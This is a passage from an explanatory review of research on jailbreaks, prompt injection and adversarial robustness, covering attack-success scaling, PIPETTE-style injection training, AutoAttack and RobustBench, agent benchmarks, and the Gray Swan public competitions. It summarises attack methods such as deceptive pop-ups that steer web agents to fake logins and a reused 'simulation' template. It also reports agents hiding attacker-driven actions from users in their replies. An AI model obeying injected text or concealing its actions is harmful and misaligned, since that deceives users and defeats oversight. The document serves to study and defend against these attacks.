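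Training made a larger difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, from successive stages of its training. All three attacks had an ASR of 100% on the first version, which had only learned to predict text. After fine-tuning on example answers, the ASRs fell to 31% for GCG, 42% for PAIR and 50% for templates. The model was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally on tasks with checkable answers. After these two stages, the ASRs rose back to 54%, 79% and 90% respectively, in the version a developer would normally release.

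Even training meant to improve safety can have mixed effects. On a version of Qwen3 4B with additional safety training, the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR fell from 98% to 75%, but that of GCG rose from 36% to 67%. The ASR of templates hardly changed.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that larger models are not reliably more robust unless they have had safety training. During adversarial training, larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. Doubling the computation used for both attacks and adversarial training raised the attack success rate, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continued, defending a large enough model would take less computation than attacking it, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

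### Stronger attackers and stronger targets

When language models write the attacks, the attacker's ability matters as well as the target's. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, using 50 harmful requests, four attack methods and up to 25 attempts. Safety training can make a model refuse to attack another, so they first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove that training.

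They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. If $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, the typical relationship was

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) \approx 1.73\,\bigl[\text{logit}(a)-\text{logit}(t)\bigr] - 0.79$$

where $\text{logit}(p)$ is the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The slope of 1.73 means that the ASR changes quickly as the gap in scores changes. An attacker that scores 62%, about the best in the study, should have an ASR of 68% on a target that scores 40%, 31% on an equal, and 9% on a target that scores 80%.

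Panfilov and colleagues also changed the model that scored the attacker's attempts while keeping the attacker the same. A more capable scorer was better at picking the most promising attempt, but made almost no difference to the attack's success when all 25 attempts counted. The attacker's test scores in subjects such as psychology predicted its success better than those in the natural sciences, perhaps because these attacks depend on persuasion.

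Four early Llama models were much harder to jailbreak than their exam scores would suggest, while later Llama models fit the pattern. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the developers' safety training explains the exceptions, since Llama 2 was known for refusing even harmless requests. Safety training may also affect the rest of the curve, because more capable models are usually newer and may have had better safety training. The curve therefore doesn't show that capability itself protects a model. The evidence about attackers is stronger because many of them faced the same target.

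Panfilov and colleagues use the curve to forecast that people will become less effective at jailbreaking as models improve. They give the human attacker an exam score of 89.8%, which may be a poor measure of a person's skill at finding weaknesses. They acknowledge that a weak model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its exam score suggests. The forecast is also for a single attacker, whereas a public chatbot faces many. In Nasr and colleagues' prompt injection competition, every scenario had at least one successful attacker.

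For prompt injection, more capable targets may even be more vulnerable. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same search against three agents, using the same 4-billion-parameter model to write the attacks. The attack success rate was 17.5% on Llama 3.1 8B, 70.0% on Qwen3.6 27B and 92.5% on GPT-OSS-20B, although OpenAI had trained that model to prioritise the user's instructions.

The Llama agent completed only 40% of its ordinary tasks, so attacks on it may have failed because it couldn't carry out the attacker's task either. Low ability can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-OSS-20B completed only 51% and was the easiest to hijack. The models came from different developers and differed in many ways besides size, so separating the causes would require changing one factor at a time. Salbego (2026) describes this approach in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*,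 based on tests of 14 models.

### More reasoning before answering

Some language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a developer can let them reason for longer. Varying the reasoning time makes a cleaner experiment than comparing two models, because the parameters stay the same. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, ran this experiment on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini. More reasoning reduced the ASR of a variety of attacks, in many cases almost to zero, without any adversarial training for the tasks, but it didn't help in some important cases.

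Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust. One likely reason is that a model may write something harmful or secret while working out that it should refuse, and a longer chain gives it more chances to do this. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough, because attackers can sometimes extract it, and a model that uses tools while reasoning may act before it reaches its final answer.

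How much a model gains from extra reasoning also depends on how robust it already is. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps most when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. Adversarial training includes attacked inputs in that data, so robust models should gain more than fragile ones, and the experiments supported this. Fragile models also benefited when the researchers reduced the attack budget, which kept the inputs closer to the training data.

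### Variety in the training attacks

Developers often protect an agent by attacking it themselves and then training it on the attacks that worked. He and colleagues used RL-Hammer and PISmith to test whether a larger collection of successful attacks gives better protection. Both programs use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections.

Each program attacked two small models on 560 practice tasks. The researchers then trained the models on the successful injections in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded the agent for completing the user's task without obeying the injection, while supervised fine-tuning taught it to act as it would have without one. They then tried three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks from AgentDojo and recorded the ASR of whichever attack did best. The table also includes a third program, which He and colleagues designed themselves as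 part of a system called PIPETTE.

| Model | Attack program | Successful injections | Practice tasks hijacked | ASR after reinforcement learning | ASR after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33.4% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 68.8% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 70.5% | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.2% | 25.0% | 15.0% |
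| Llama 3.1 8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.3% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 41.1% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found more successful injections than RL-Hammer on both models, but training on them gave worse protection in three of the four comparisons. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the largest gap was 19 hijacked tasks against 11. The other gaps were only one or two tasks. The 40 tasks were also chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them. The results show that training on more attacks doesn't guarantee better protection, but they are weak evidence that it makes protection worse.

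He and colleagues suspect that both programs kept repeating a few tricks, such as claiming that the user's task was already finished. The programs' features for encouraging variety mostly reward different wording. To measure variety of method, the researchers had a language model describe how each injection worked, then grouped the descriptions into basic strategies. They scored from 0 to 1 how well these strategies explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. For Qwen3 4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its training.

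PIPETTE's attack program gets an extra reward when a successful injection uses a strategy that earlier ones don't cover. Its score on the unfamiliar attacks reached about 0.6 on Qwen3 4B, and training on its injections gave the lowest ASR in all four settings. These results support the idea that variety matters, but they don't isolate its effect, because PIPETTE also collected the most injections. A cleaner test would keep the number of injections equal and vary only the number of strategies.

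The ASRs after fine-tuning look better than those after reinforcement learning, but fine-tuning also did more damage to the agents' ordinary work, and an agent that gives up easily is hard to hijack. After fine-tuning on RL-Hammer's injections, Llama 3.1 8B completed only 15% of ordinary tasks, compared with 40% before. To avoid this, PIPETTE uses a training method that rewards each word the agent writes if that word would be more likely after an instruction to ignore the injection than after an instruction to obey it. With this method, both models completed slightly more ordinary tasks than they had before any training.

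The complete system also did well against attackers who could revise their injections up to about 250 times. Under the stronger of two searches, it reduced the ASR from 70.0% to 5.0% on Qwen3.6 27B and from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B. However, the search used general instructions that didn't mention PIPETTE, and the model writing the attacks had only 4 billion parameters. A stronger and better informed attacker would probably hijack these agents more often, because more capable attackers did better in Panfilov and colleagues' experiments, and knowing how the defence worked helped attackers against MELON.

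## Benchmarks, leaderboards and public competitions

He and colleagues chose the attacks, the tasks and the number of attempts for their own tests of PIPETTE, as most designers of defences do, so their figures are hard to compare with anyone else's. A shared test runs the same attacks on every defence under the same budget, but the attacks aren't adapted to each defence, and breaking a defence often requires that. Public competitions let people adapt their attacks freely, but nobody controls how much effort goes into each model.

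### AutoAttack

Anyone who runs PGD has to choose a step size and a number of steps, and a bad choice can make a weak network look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which uses the same settings on every network:

1. APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls. It takes 100 steps to raise the usual training loss.
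2. APGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine most likely wrong classes, with 100 steps for each.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, instead of the most harmful change within the budget. It also tries nine classes.
4. Square Attack, which sees only the network's scores. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

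Each attack runs only on the images that survived the earlier ones, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four.

The second loss is there because the usual one has a blind spot. A network gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. If the right class is far enough ahead, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the gradient becomes zero, so PGD has nothing to follow. A designer can cause this by accident, because multiplying every score by 1,000 changes none of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's loss is

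$$-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the right class, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the right class scores 10 and the next two score 4 and 2, the loss is −6/8, or −0.75. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves it at −0.75. The loss is positive only when the network gets the image wrong. (AutoAttack uses a variant of this formula that aims at a chosen class.)

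The four attacks can lower the same network's accuracy by very different amounts. A CIFAR-10 network by Xiao and colleagues had 79.28% accuracy on clean images, and FAB didn't lower it at all. APGD with the second loss cut it to 32.34%, and all four attacks together cut it to 18.50%. More often the attacks have similar results. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, three of them left accuracy between 44.28% and 44.75%. The combination left a slightly lower 44.04%, because the attacks succeeded on slightly different images.

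Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic models. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. For the remaining model, the result was within 0.03 points of the published figure, which had taken far more computation to obtain.

### The RobustBench leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard built around AutoAttack. The organisers run the test themselves, and the attack may change each colour value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. Designers must publish a paper on their method and normally hand over the trained model. The organisers may list a model they don't have, but they mark the result as unverified and can remove it later.

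The RobustBench leaderboard accepts only classifiers that generally have a non-zero gradient with respect to the input, always give the same answer for the same image, and don't solve an optimisation problem each time they run. These rules keep out defences that make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust. The first rule excludes thermometer encoding, and the second excludes randomised smoothing in its usual form, even though smoothing comes with a proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues know of no standard test that works reliably on defences that break these rules, so they would rather exclude a good defence than list an inflated score.

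AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that meets the rules, so it issues a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. As in Carlini and colleagues' checklist, this suggests that the gradient is misleading. Xiao and colleagues' network, which they had reported as 52.4% accurate under attack, set off the warning. When the organisers ran Square Attack from 30 starting points instead of one, the network's accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. The leaderboard therefore has a second column for the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and RobustBench invites outsiders to submit better attacks.

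Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the leaderboard with ordinary image classifiers in July 2026. These were the most robust models at the time, in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 75.28 | 62.12 |
| Accuracy without an attack | 93.6 | 78.80 |
| Best ordinary model, without an attack | 99.50 | 91.00 |

Defences have improved on CIFAR-10, from 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network to 66.56% for the leader in early 2021 and 75.28% now. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Researchers may have run out of ideas, or they may have moved on to language models and stopped submitting.

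Both leaders use *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which removes small variations around the average from the internal values of an adversarially trained network. On the network behind the CIFAR-10 record, this raised accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack from 76.36% to 78.21% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.05 points. Most of the record-holder's robustness therefore comes from adversarial training.

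The gap of 6 to 12 points between these models and the best ordinary ones overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models also use different designs and often more data. Bunzel tried to match each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, and the average gap was 7.6 points for the 8/255 models on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages cover every robust model listed, including old and weak ones. More than half of the CIFAR-10 matches were approximate, because nobody had published the accuracy of an ordinary network with exactly the same design.

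Results labelled "AutoAttack" don't always come from the same test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB, cut the steps from 100 to 40 and used a quarter of the test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. The paper discloses all of this, and the difference is small, but neighbouring models on a leaderboard can be closer together than that.

The more serious problem is that AutoAttack is public, so a designer can run it on successive versions of a defence and keep the one with the best score. That version might be the most robust, or it might only be the hardest for those four attacks to break. Similarly, Croce and colleagues worried that new attacks were becoming too specialised because researchers kept testing them on the same two defences. The two best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' network differed by only 0.03 points.

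### Reporting the whole curve

RobustBench measures each network at a single budget, and the order could be different at another. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, a paper from July 2026, propose measuring robustness at every budget at once. Let $d(x)$ be the size of the smallest change to image $x$ that makes the network wrong, or zero if it is already wrong. The robustness curve is

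$$\rho(\epsilon) = \text{the share of test images with } d(x) > \epsilon$$

At a perturbation budget of $\epsilon = 0$, robust accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. It falls as the budget grows, until every image can be misclassified. RobustBench reports accuracy at $\epsilon = 0$ and at one other budget.

Drawing the curve doesn't require a new attack for every budget, because some attacks, such as FAB, search directly for the smallest change that fools the network. Scionis and colleagues combined several attacks of this type and divided a fixed number of queries among them. Starting from zero, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack brought the greatest improvement per query on 17 networks. The resulting combination worked almost as well on 13 other networks.

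Like robust accuracy at a single budget, the measured curve is an upper bound, so extra queries can only lower it. If a test with few queries already puts a new defence below an old one at every budget, the designer may not need to run a test with more queries, since it can't raise the new defence's curve.

Scionis and colleagues rank the networks by the area under each curve, which equals the average of $d(x)$. They divide it by the area for an imaginary network that does as well on each image as the best real network in the comparison. Suppose that fooling network A takes changes of 0.02 and 0.04 on two images, and fooling network B takes 0.03 and 0.01. Fooling the imaginary network then takes 0.03 and 0.04, an average of 0.035. Network A averages 0.03 and scores 86%, while B averages 0.02 and scores 57%.

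Ranking the networks by area instead of by accuracy at one budget changed the order at the top. At 8/255, two of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks tied at 67.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one by Gowal and colleagues had 66.5%. By area, Gowal and colleagues' network came first with 87.7%, about four points ahead of the other two, so its accuracy must fall more slowly at larger budgets. The way of measuring a change affected the ranking even more. The same network came 13th when the limit was on how many values could change, 14th when it was on the total change, and 16th when it was on the change's Euclidean length.

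The area gives weight to large changes, which may matter little in practice and can eventually make an image unrecognisable. A network's score also depends on which other networks are in the comparison. And all the attacks use gradients, so, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge, a defence that hides its gradients could score higher than it deserves. At RobustBench's budgets, their attacks were on average 0.2 points weaker than AutoAttack for the 13 new networks. Publishing the curve seems clearly worthwhile, since readers can then look up the budget they care about, but replacing the leaderboard's single budget with a single area is harder to justify.

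### Shared tests for language models

A shared test for chatbots has to specify what the attacker asks for and what counts as success. HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues released in 2024, provides 510 harmful requests and a classifier trained to judge the answers. It also fixes the answer length at 512 tokens, because a model that refuses at first may comply if it keeps writing. Researchers can compare any jailbreak with others on the same requests, using the same classifier.

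AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released the same year, also specifies the environment. It simulates an office, a chat service, a bank and a travel agency, and combines 97 ordinary tasks with an attacker's goals to make 629 tests. A program checks the result, for instance by looking at whether money has left the account, which avoids the mistakes a language model judge could make. The program can detect whether the attacker's action happened, but not whether the user would have noticed.

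Both benchmarks allow new attacks, but many researchers test a defence only with the attack texts that came with the benchmark. Those texts become less informative over time, because developers can train models to resist them and filters to recognise their wording. A score near zero on old attacks, like GPT-5 Mini's on AgentDojo without any defence, can therefore mean that the model was trained on them.

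A benchmark's requests and tasks stay useful longer than its attacks, but they also become outdated as agents are put to new uses. A benchmark of office tools, for example, does not cover agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for agents, including AgentDojo. None covers both of these newer uses, and none is regularly updated.

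### Web agents with ten tries per page

A benchmark can slow this ageing by specifying how to search for attacks instead of supplying finished ones. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) does this for agents that use websites. The attacker controls a pop-up on a page the agent visits. The pop-up looks harmless, perhaps asking the agent to sign in again, but its button leads to a fake login page, a permission request or a malicious download. The address the button leads to doesn't appear on the screen.

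Zhang and colleagues test two kinds of agent on 180 pages each. A computer-use agent receives only a screenshot, while a browser-use agent also receives a list of the page's buttons and links. For each page and defence, a language model receives a description of the defence and uses the defence's response to rewrite the pop-up after each failure. It gets at most ten tries, including the original pop-up, and stops at the first success. The researchers then run the agent three more times on the best page found. An attack succeeds only if the agent completes the harmful action, such as typing a username into the fake login page, before the defence raises an alarm.

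The average success rate was 91.99% over 11 defences for the browser-use agent, and 91.87% over 10 defences for the computer-use agent. These are the results for four of the defences, in per cent:

| Defence | Browser-use, fixed pop-ups | Browser-use, adapted | Computer-use, fixed pop-ups | Computer-use, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 | – | 92.0 | – |
| WARD-2B (trained detector) | 87.0 | 92.0 | 91.5 | 96.1 |
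| SnapGuard (screenshot detector) | 15.9 | 80.6 | 24.3 | 78.3 |
| DeAction (checks each action) | 70.4 | 74.1 | 60.9 | 88.3 |
| ICD (examples in the instructions) | 90.9 | 95.2 | 36.9 | 69.8 |

Adaptation explains only part of the high averages. Without a defence, the fixed pop-ups worked about 90% of the time, and most defences did not lower that rate. Averaged over the defences, the fixed pop-ups still succeeded 81% of the time against the browser-use agent and 78% against the computer-use agent. Adaptation mattered mainly against the few defences that had seemed to work. SnapGuard had stopped most of the fixed pop-ups because their pages looked unusually simple, rather than because it detected an attack. Within ten tries, the attacker usually found a page that passed.

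The benchmark also includes an outdated attack set, the pop-ups from an earlier benchmark. Several of the same defences reduced the pop-ups' success rate to nearly zero. The pop-ups stated the malicious task openly, so a detector could catch them by looking for suspicious wording.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The attacks' success rate fell to 0% for both agents, but the detector also flagged 38.9% of harmless pop-ups for the computer-use agent and 76.7% for the browser-use agent, compared with 1.1% before. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. A leaderboard that listed only attack success rates would have ranked it first despite these false alarms. The 0% was also measured on the pages it was trained on, so it doesn't cover new pages adapted to get past the detector.

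All of these results come from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that served as both the agent and the attacker. The pages also worked on two other open models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. More capable agents might be more suspicious, though a more capable attacker would probably write better pop-ups.

### The 2025 competition

The security company Gray Swan has run two large public competitions in which people attacked AI agents for prizes. The first lasted from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants tried to make an agent break its rules, for example by showing one patient another's medical records. They succeeded at least once with every model on every kind of target behaviour.

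Attacks that came directly from the user had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 5.7%, compared with 27.1% for prompt injections hidden in something the agent read. For forbidden actions, such as a prohibited purchase, the gap was wider, at 4.2% against 36.8%. Agents seem more likely to obey text that arrives through a tool. But the size of the gap is uncertain, because the people who chose each method, and the scenarios they used it in, may also have differed.

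These rates count successes per user session, and one session could contain many attempts. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, compared with the published average of 12.7%.

The organisers selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, models misbehaved on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models tended to work on the others too, while the weaker models were vulnerable to attacks that had worked on almost any other model. Models from the same developer also tended to share weaknesses.

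The jump in success rate between one attack and ten affects how to interpret the figures that developers publish. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI report prompt injection results in system cards, documents released with a model that describe its abilities and risks. Anthropic has also used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, in its evaluations. The companies' figures can be compared only if their tests and the number of attempts match.

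### The 2026 competition

Success was harder in the second competition because the agent had to carry out the attacker's instruction and also hide this from the user in its final reply. For instance, an assistant asked to check for urgent emails might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. The ASR per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

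Even the 0.5% rate leaves attackers many opportunities. At least one person succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. On every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that people were running out of attacks that worked.

However, the attackers had advantages that few real attackers would have. They could read the whole conversation up to the point of the attack, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability in a single turn. This is a slight overstatement, because a more skilled or persistent attacker could do better under the same rules.

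To study transfer, the researchers took 2,679 successful attacks and ran each one again on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5. Between 44% and 81% of those 44 (about 19 to 36 attacks) worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack must exploit something fundamental about how language models follow instructions to beat a robust model. But the people who beat Opus 4.5 may simply have been the best attackers, whose attacks would have worked on any model. Participants could also try an attack on several models while writing it, so some attacks may have transferred because participants had already adjusted them for other models. With only 44 attacks, each percentage has a margin of error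 of up to about 15 points.

The developer seemed to matter more than the model's general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science exam, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8%. The Claude and GPT models did better than most others. Across all 13 models, the correlation between exam score and ASR was −0.31, which was not statistically significant. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.3, so ability could still have a fairly strong protective effect. Within the Claude family, the more capable models had lower ASRs, with 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5.

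The first competition had a similar result. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. This fits the Tulu 3 experiments, in which the stage of training changed the attack success rate far more than model size did in tests of other models.

The two competitions can't show whether agents became safer between 2025 and 2026. The second had newer models, but it also counted attempts instead of sessions and required the agent to hide what it had done.

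### What participants had reason to do

The first competition awarded its $171,800 prize pool for the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model. Participants who found a working attack therefore had an incentive to reuse it quickly wherever it might work. Participants also reused attacks in the second competition, which had a $40,000 pool. One template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, accounts for 63 successful attacks across 21 scenarios and 9 models, nearly all with the same wording. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but still counted copies with one word changed.

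A real attacker who wants one company's data does not need to succeed in 21 scenarios. The number of successes in a competition is therefore some evidence of how easily attacks can be reused, but much weaker evidence of how hard it is to break into one particular system.

Participants could also choose which model to attack. In the second competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro received 19,600 attempts and Opus 4.5 received 12,000. If people mostly repeated proven attacks on weak models and experimented on strong ones, the difference in attack success rate would exaggerate the difference in robustness. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes, so the results depend partly on which models they tried.

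As a precaution, Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and listed the models in a different order for each participant. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers showed no clear relationship with the attack success rate. Rerunning the same attacks on every model also removes differences in effort at that stage. In that test, 2.5% of the attacks worked on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B, so Gemini was no longer the weakest model. The test still favours robust models somewhat, because it includes the attacks that originally succeeded against each model, and only 44 of those 2,679 were against Opus 4.5.

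In the first competition, an automated judge made the initial decision, and participants could appeal to human experts. They also had an incentive to appeal when the judge wrongly rejected their attack, but not when it wrongly accepted one. In the second competition, participants could try an attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 12.8% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of all attempts.

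The companies whose models were under attack also helped to pay for the competitions. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the second paper, and these companies helped to design the scenarios. Each company received the successful attacks on its own models and on open models. Sharing the attacks is a sensible way to get weaknesses fixed, but it makes the old attacks less useful as a test, because a company that trains on them will improve its score whether or not its next model resists new attacks. Gray Swan has kept most of the attacks private, which stops other developers from training on them, and plans to hold a round every quarter with new scenarios.

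## Attacks on systems in use

The organisers of a competition choose the systems, set the goals and can count every attempt. Outside competitions, attackers choose their own targets, judge whether an attack is worthwhile, and seldom publish their results. Outsiders learn about these attacks from security companies, incident databases, scans of the web and surveys of people who run machine-learning systems. This evidence is patchy, but it is the only kind that can show whether anybody attacks these systems in the ways that researchers study.

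### The objection that researchers study toy games

Most early papers on defences assume that the attacker starts from a given picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, called these "abstract, toy games" that don't relate to any specific security concern. They asked what a real attacker would be free to do, and described five possibilities:

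- The attacker must alter a given input so slightly that nobody could notice.
- The attacker may alter a given input in any way that preserves its content. A picture of a certain person must still clearly show that person.
- The attacker may supply any input that wouldn't look suspicious.
- The attacker may supply any input with a certain content or function. Malware, for instance, must still work.
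- The attacker may supply anything at all.

Defence papers mostly studied something close to the first case, but real attackers often have more freedom. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video. Viewers don't care about a border or some cropping, so the pirate has no reason to keep the changes small. Pirates already do this, sometimes by filming a television screen. A network trained to resist changes of 8/255 per colour value has no particular protection against such changes.

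An attacker may not need to make the classifier give a wrong label. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign could remove it. Gilmer and colleagues argue that where an easier route exists, the game of fooling the classifier probably leaves out something important about the system's security. They exempt older research on spam and malware, which started from real attackers, and ask other researchers to give at least one convincing example for any set of rules they study.

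### "Real attackers guess"

At a research seminar in July 2022, several people from industry remarked that "real attackers guess". This led Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues to write *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023). They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then looked at three cases.

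The first was a security company's phishing detector, which used deep learning to recognise fraudulent websites. In July 2022 it gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts then had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that fraudsters had used for decades. However, the sample would not have included fully successful attacks, because the detector would have classified those pages as harmless with high confidence.

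The second case was Facebook's spam detection system. It has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also doesn't respond immediately, so spammers get little feedback. Most experiments measure whether an attack fools one model, which would not be enough to get spam through this system.

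The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The query count made the winner's attack look less demanding, but it didn't include the hours people spent thinking.

These cases suggest that the resources an attack requires affect whether it happens. Someone who can succeed with an old trick has no reason to use a gradient attack, and a test that gives the attacker unlimited computation can't measure this effect. Apruzzese and colleagues therefore see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. In their slides, they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

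### Finding weaknesses first

Supporters of worst-case tests reply that the tests are meant to find weaknesses before attackers do. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* holds that a defence must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Google explains in *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* that it attacks its own assistants with automated programs for this reason, and uses the results to protect later versions. Gilmer and colleagues agree that researchers should consider hypothetical threats, but would give priority to realistic ones.

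A tester may also use gradients just to speed up the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients could try random changes to a file and keep the best. This takes more queries but can find the same weakness.

The attacker must be able to make those queries, though. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that outsiders usually can't query a company's network intrusion detector, and that the properties of network traffic depend on each other too closely for an attacker to adjust them freely. It concludes that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit in this field. That seems reasonable for a detector that outsiders can't query, but anyone can query a public chatbot.

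The objection about gradients is weak for language models, because gradient attacks are unreliable for text and people in the competitions wrote successful attacks by hand. Criminals could do the same, but finding out whether they do so on any scale requires records of actual cases.

### Recording cases

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Much of its structure comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. ATLAS divides an attack into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in or stealing data, and techniques, the ways of achieving them. Each case study describes one attack as a series of steps, each linked to a technique. MITRE (2026) used this method to investigate OpenClaw, an open-source agent that acts without constant supervision, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques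 that attackers depend on and defenders could therefore concentrate on blocking.

Since September 2025, ATLAS has graded techniques by the evidence behind them. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) define three grades:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in research.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
- Realized: an attacker has used it in a real incident.

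The grades help a company separate what criminals have done from what researchers have shown to be possible. But a technique needs only one incident to be graded "Realized", so the grade doesn't indicate how common the technique is or how often it works.

ATLAS had 15 case studies in October 2021 and 33 in September 2025, and EC-Council, a security training organisation, now gives the number as 57. MITRE has put more work into collecting cases, with help from companies such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so this growth doesn't mean that attacks have become four times as common. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a simpler way to submit cases and a move to monthly updates.

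The AI Incident Database has a much wider scope. Journalists, users and researchers submit cases to it, and these include discrimination and misinformation as well as attacks (*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 2025). An attack that only the victim's security team noticed is unlikely to reach it. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) found that AI security incident reporting still lacked practical standards, and proposed a common way to describe who was affected and which protective measures might help.

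### EchoLeak

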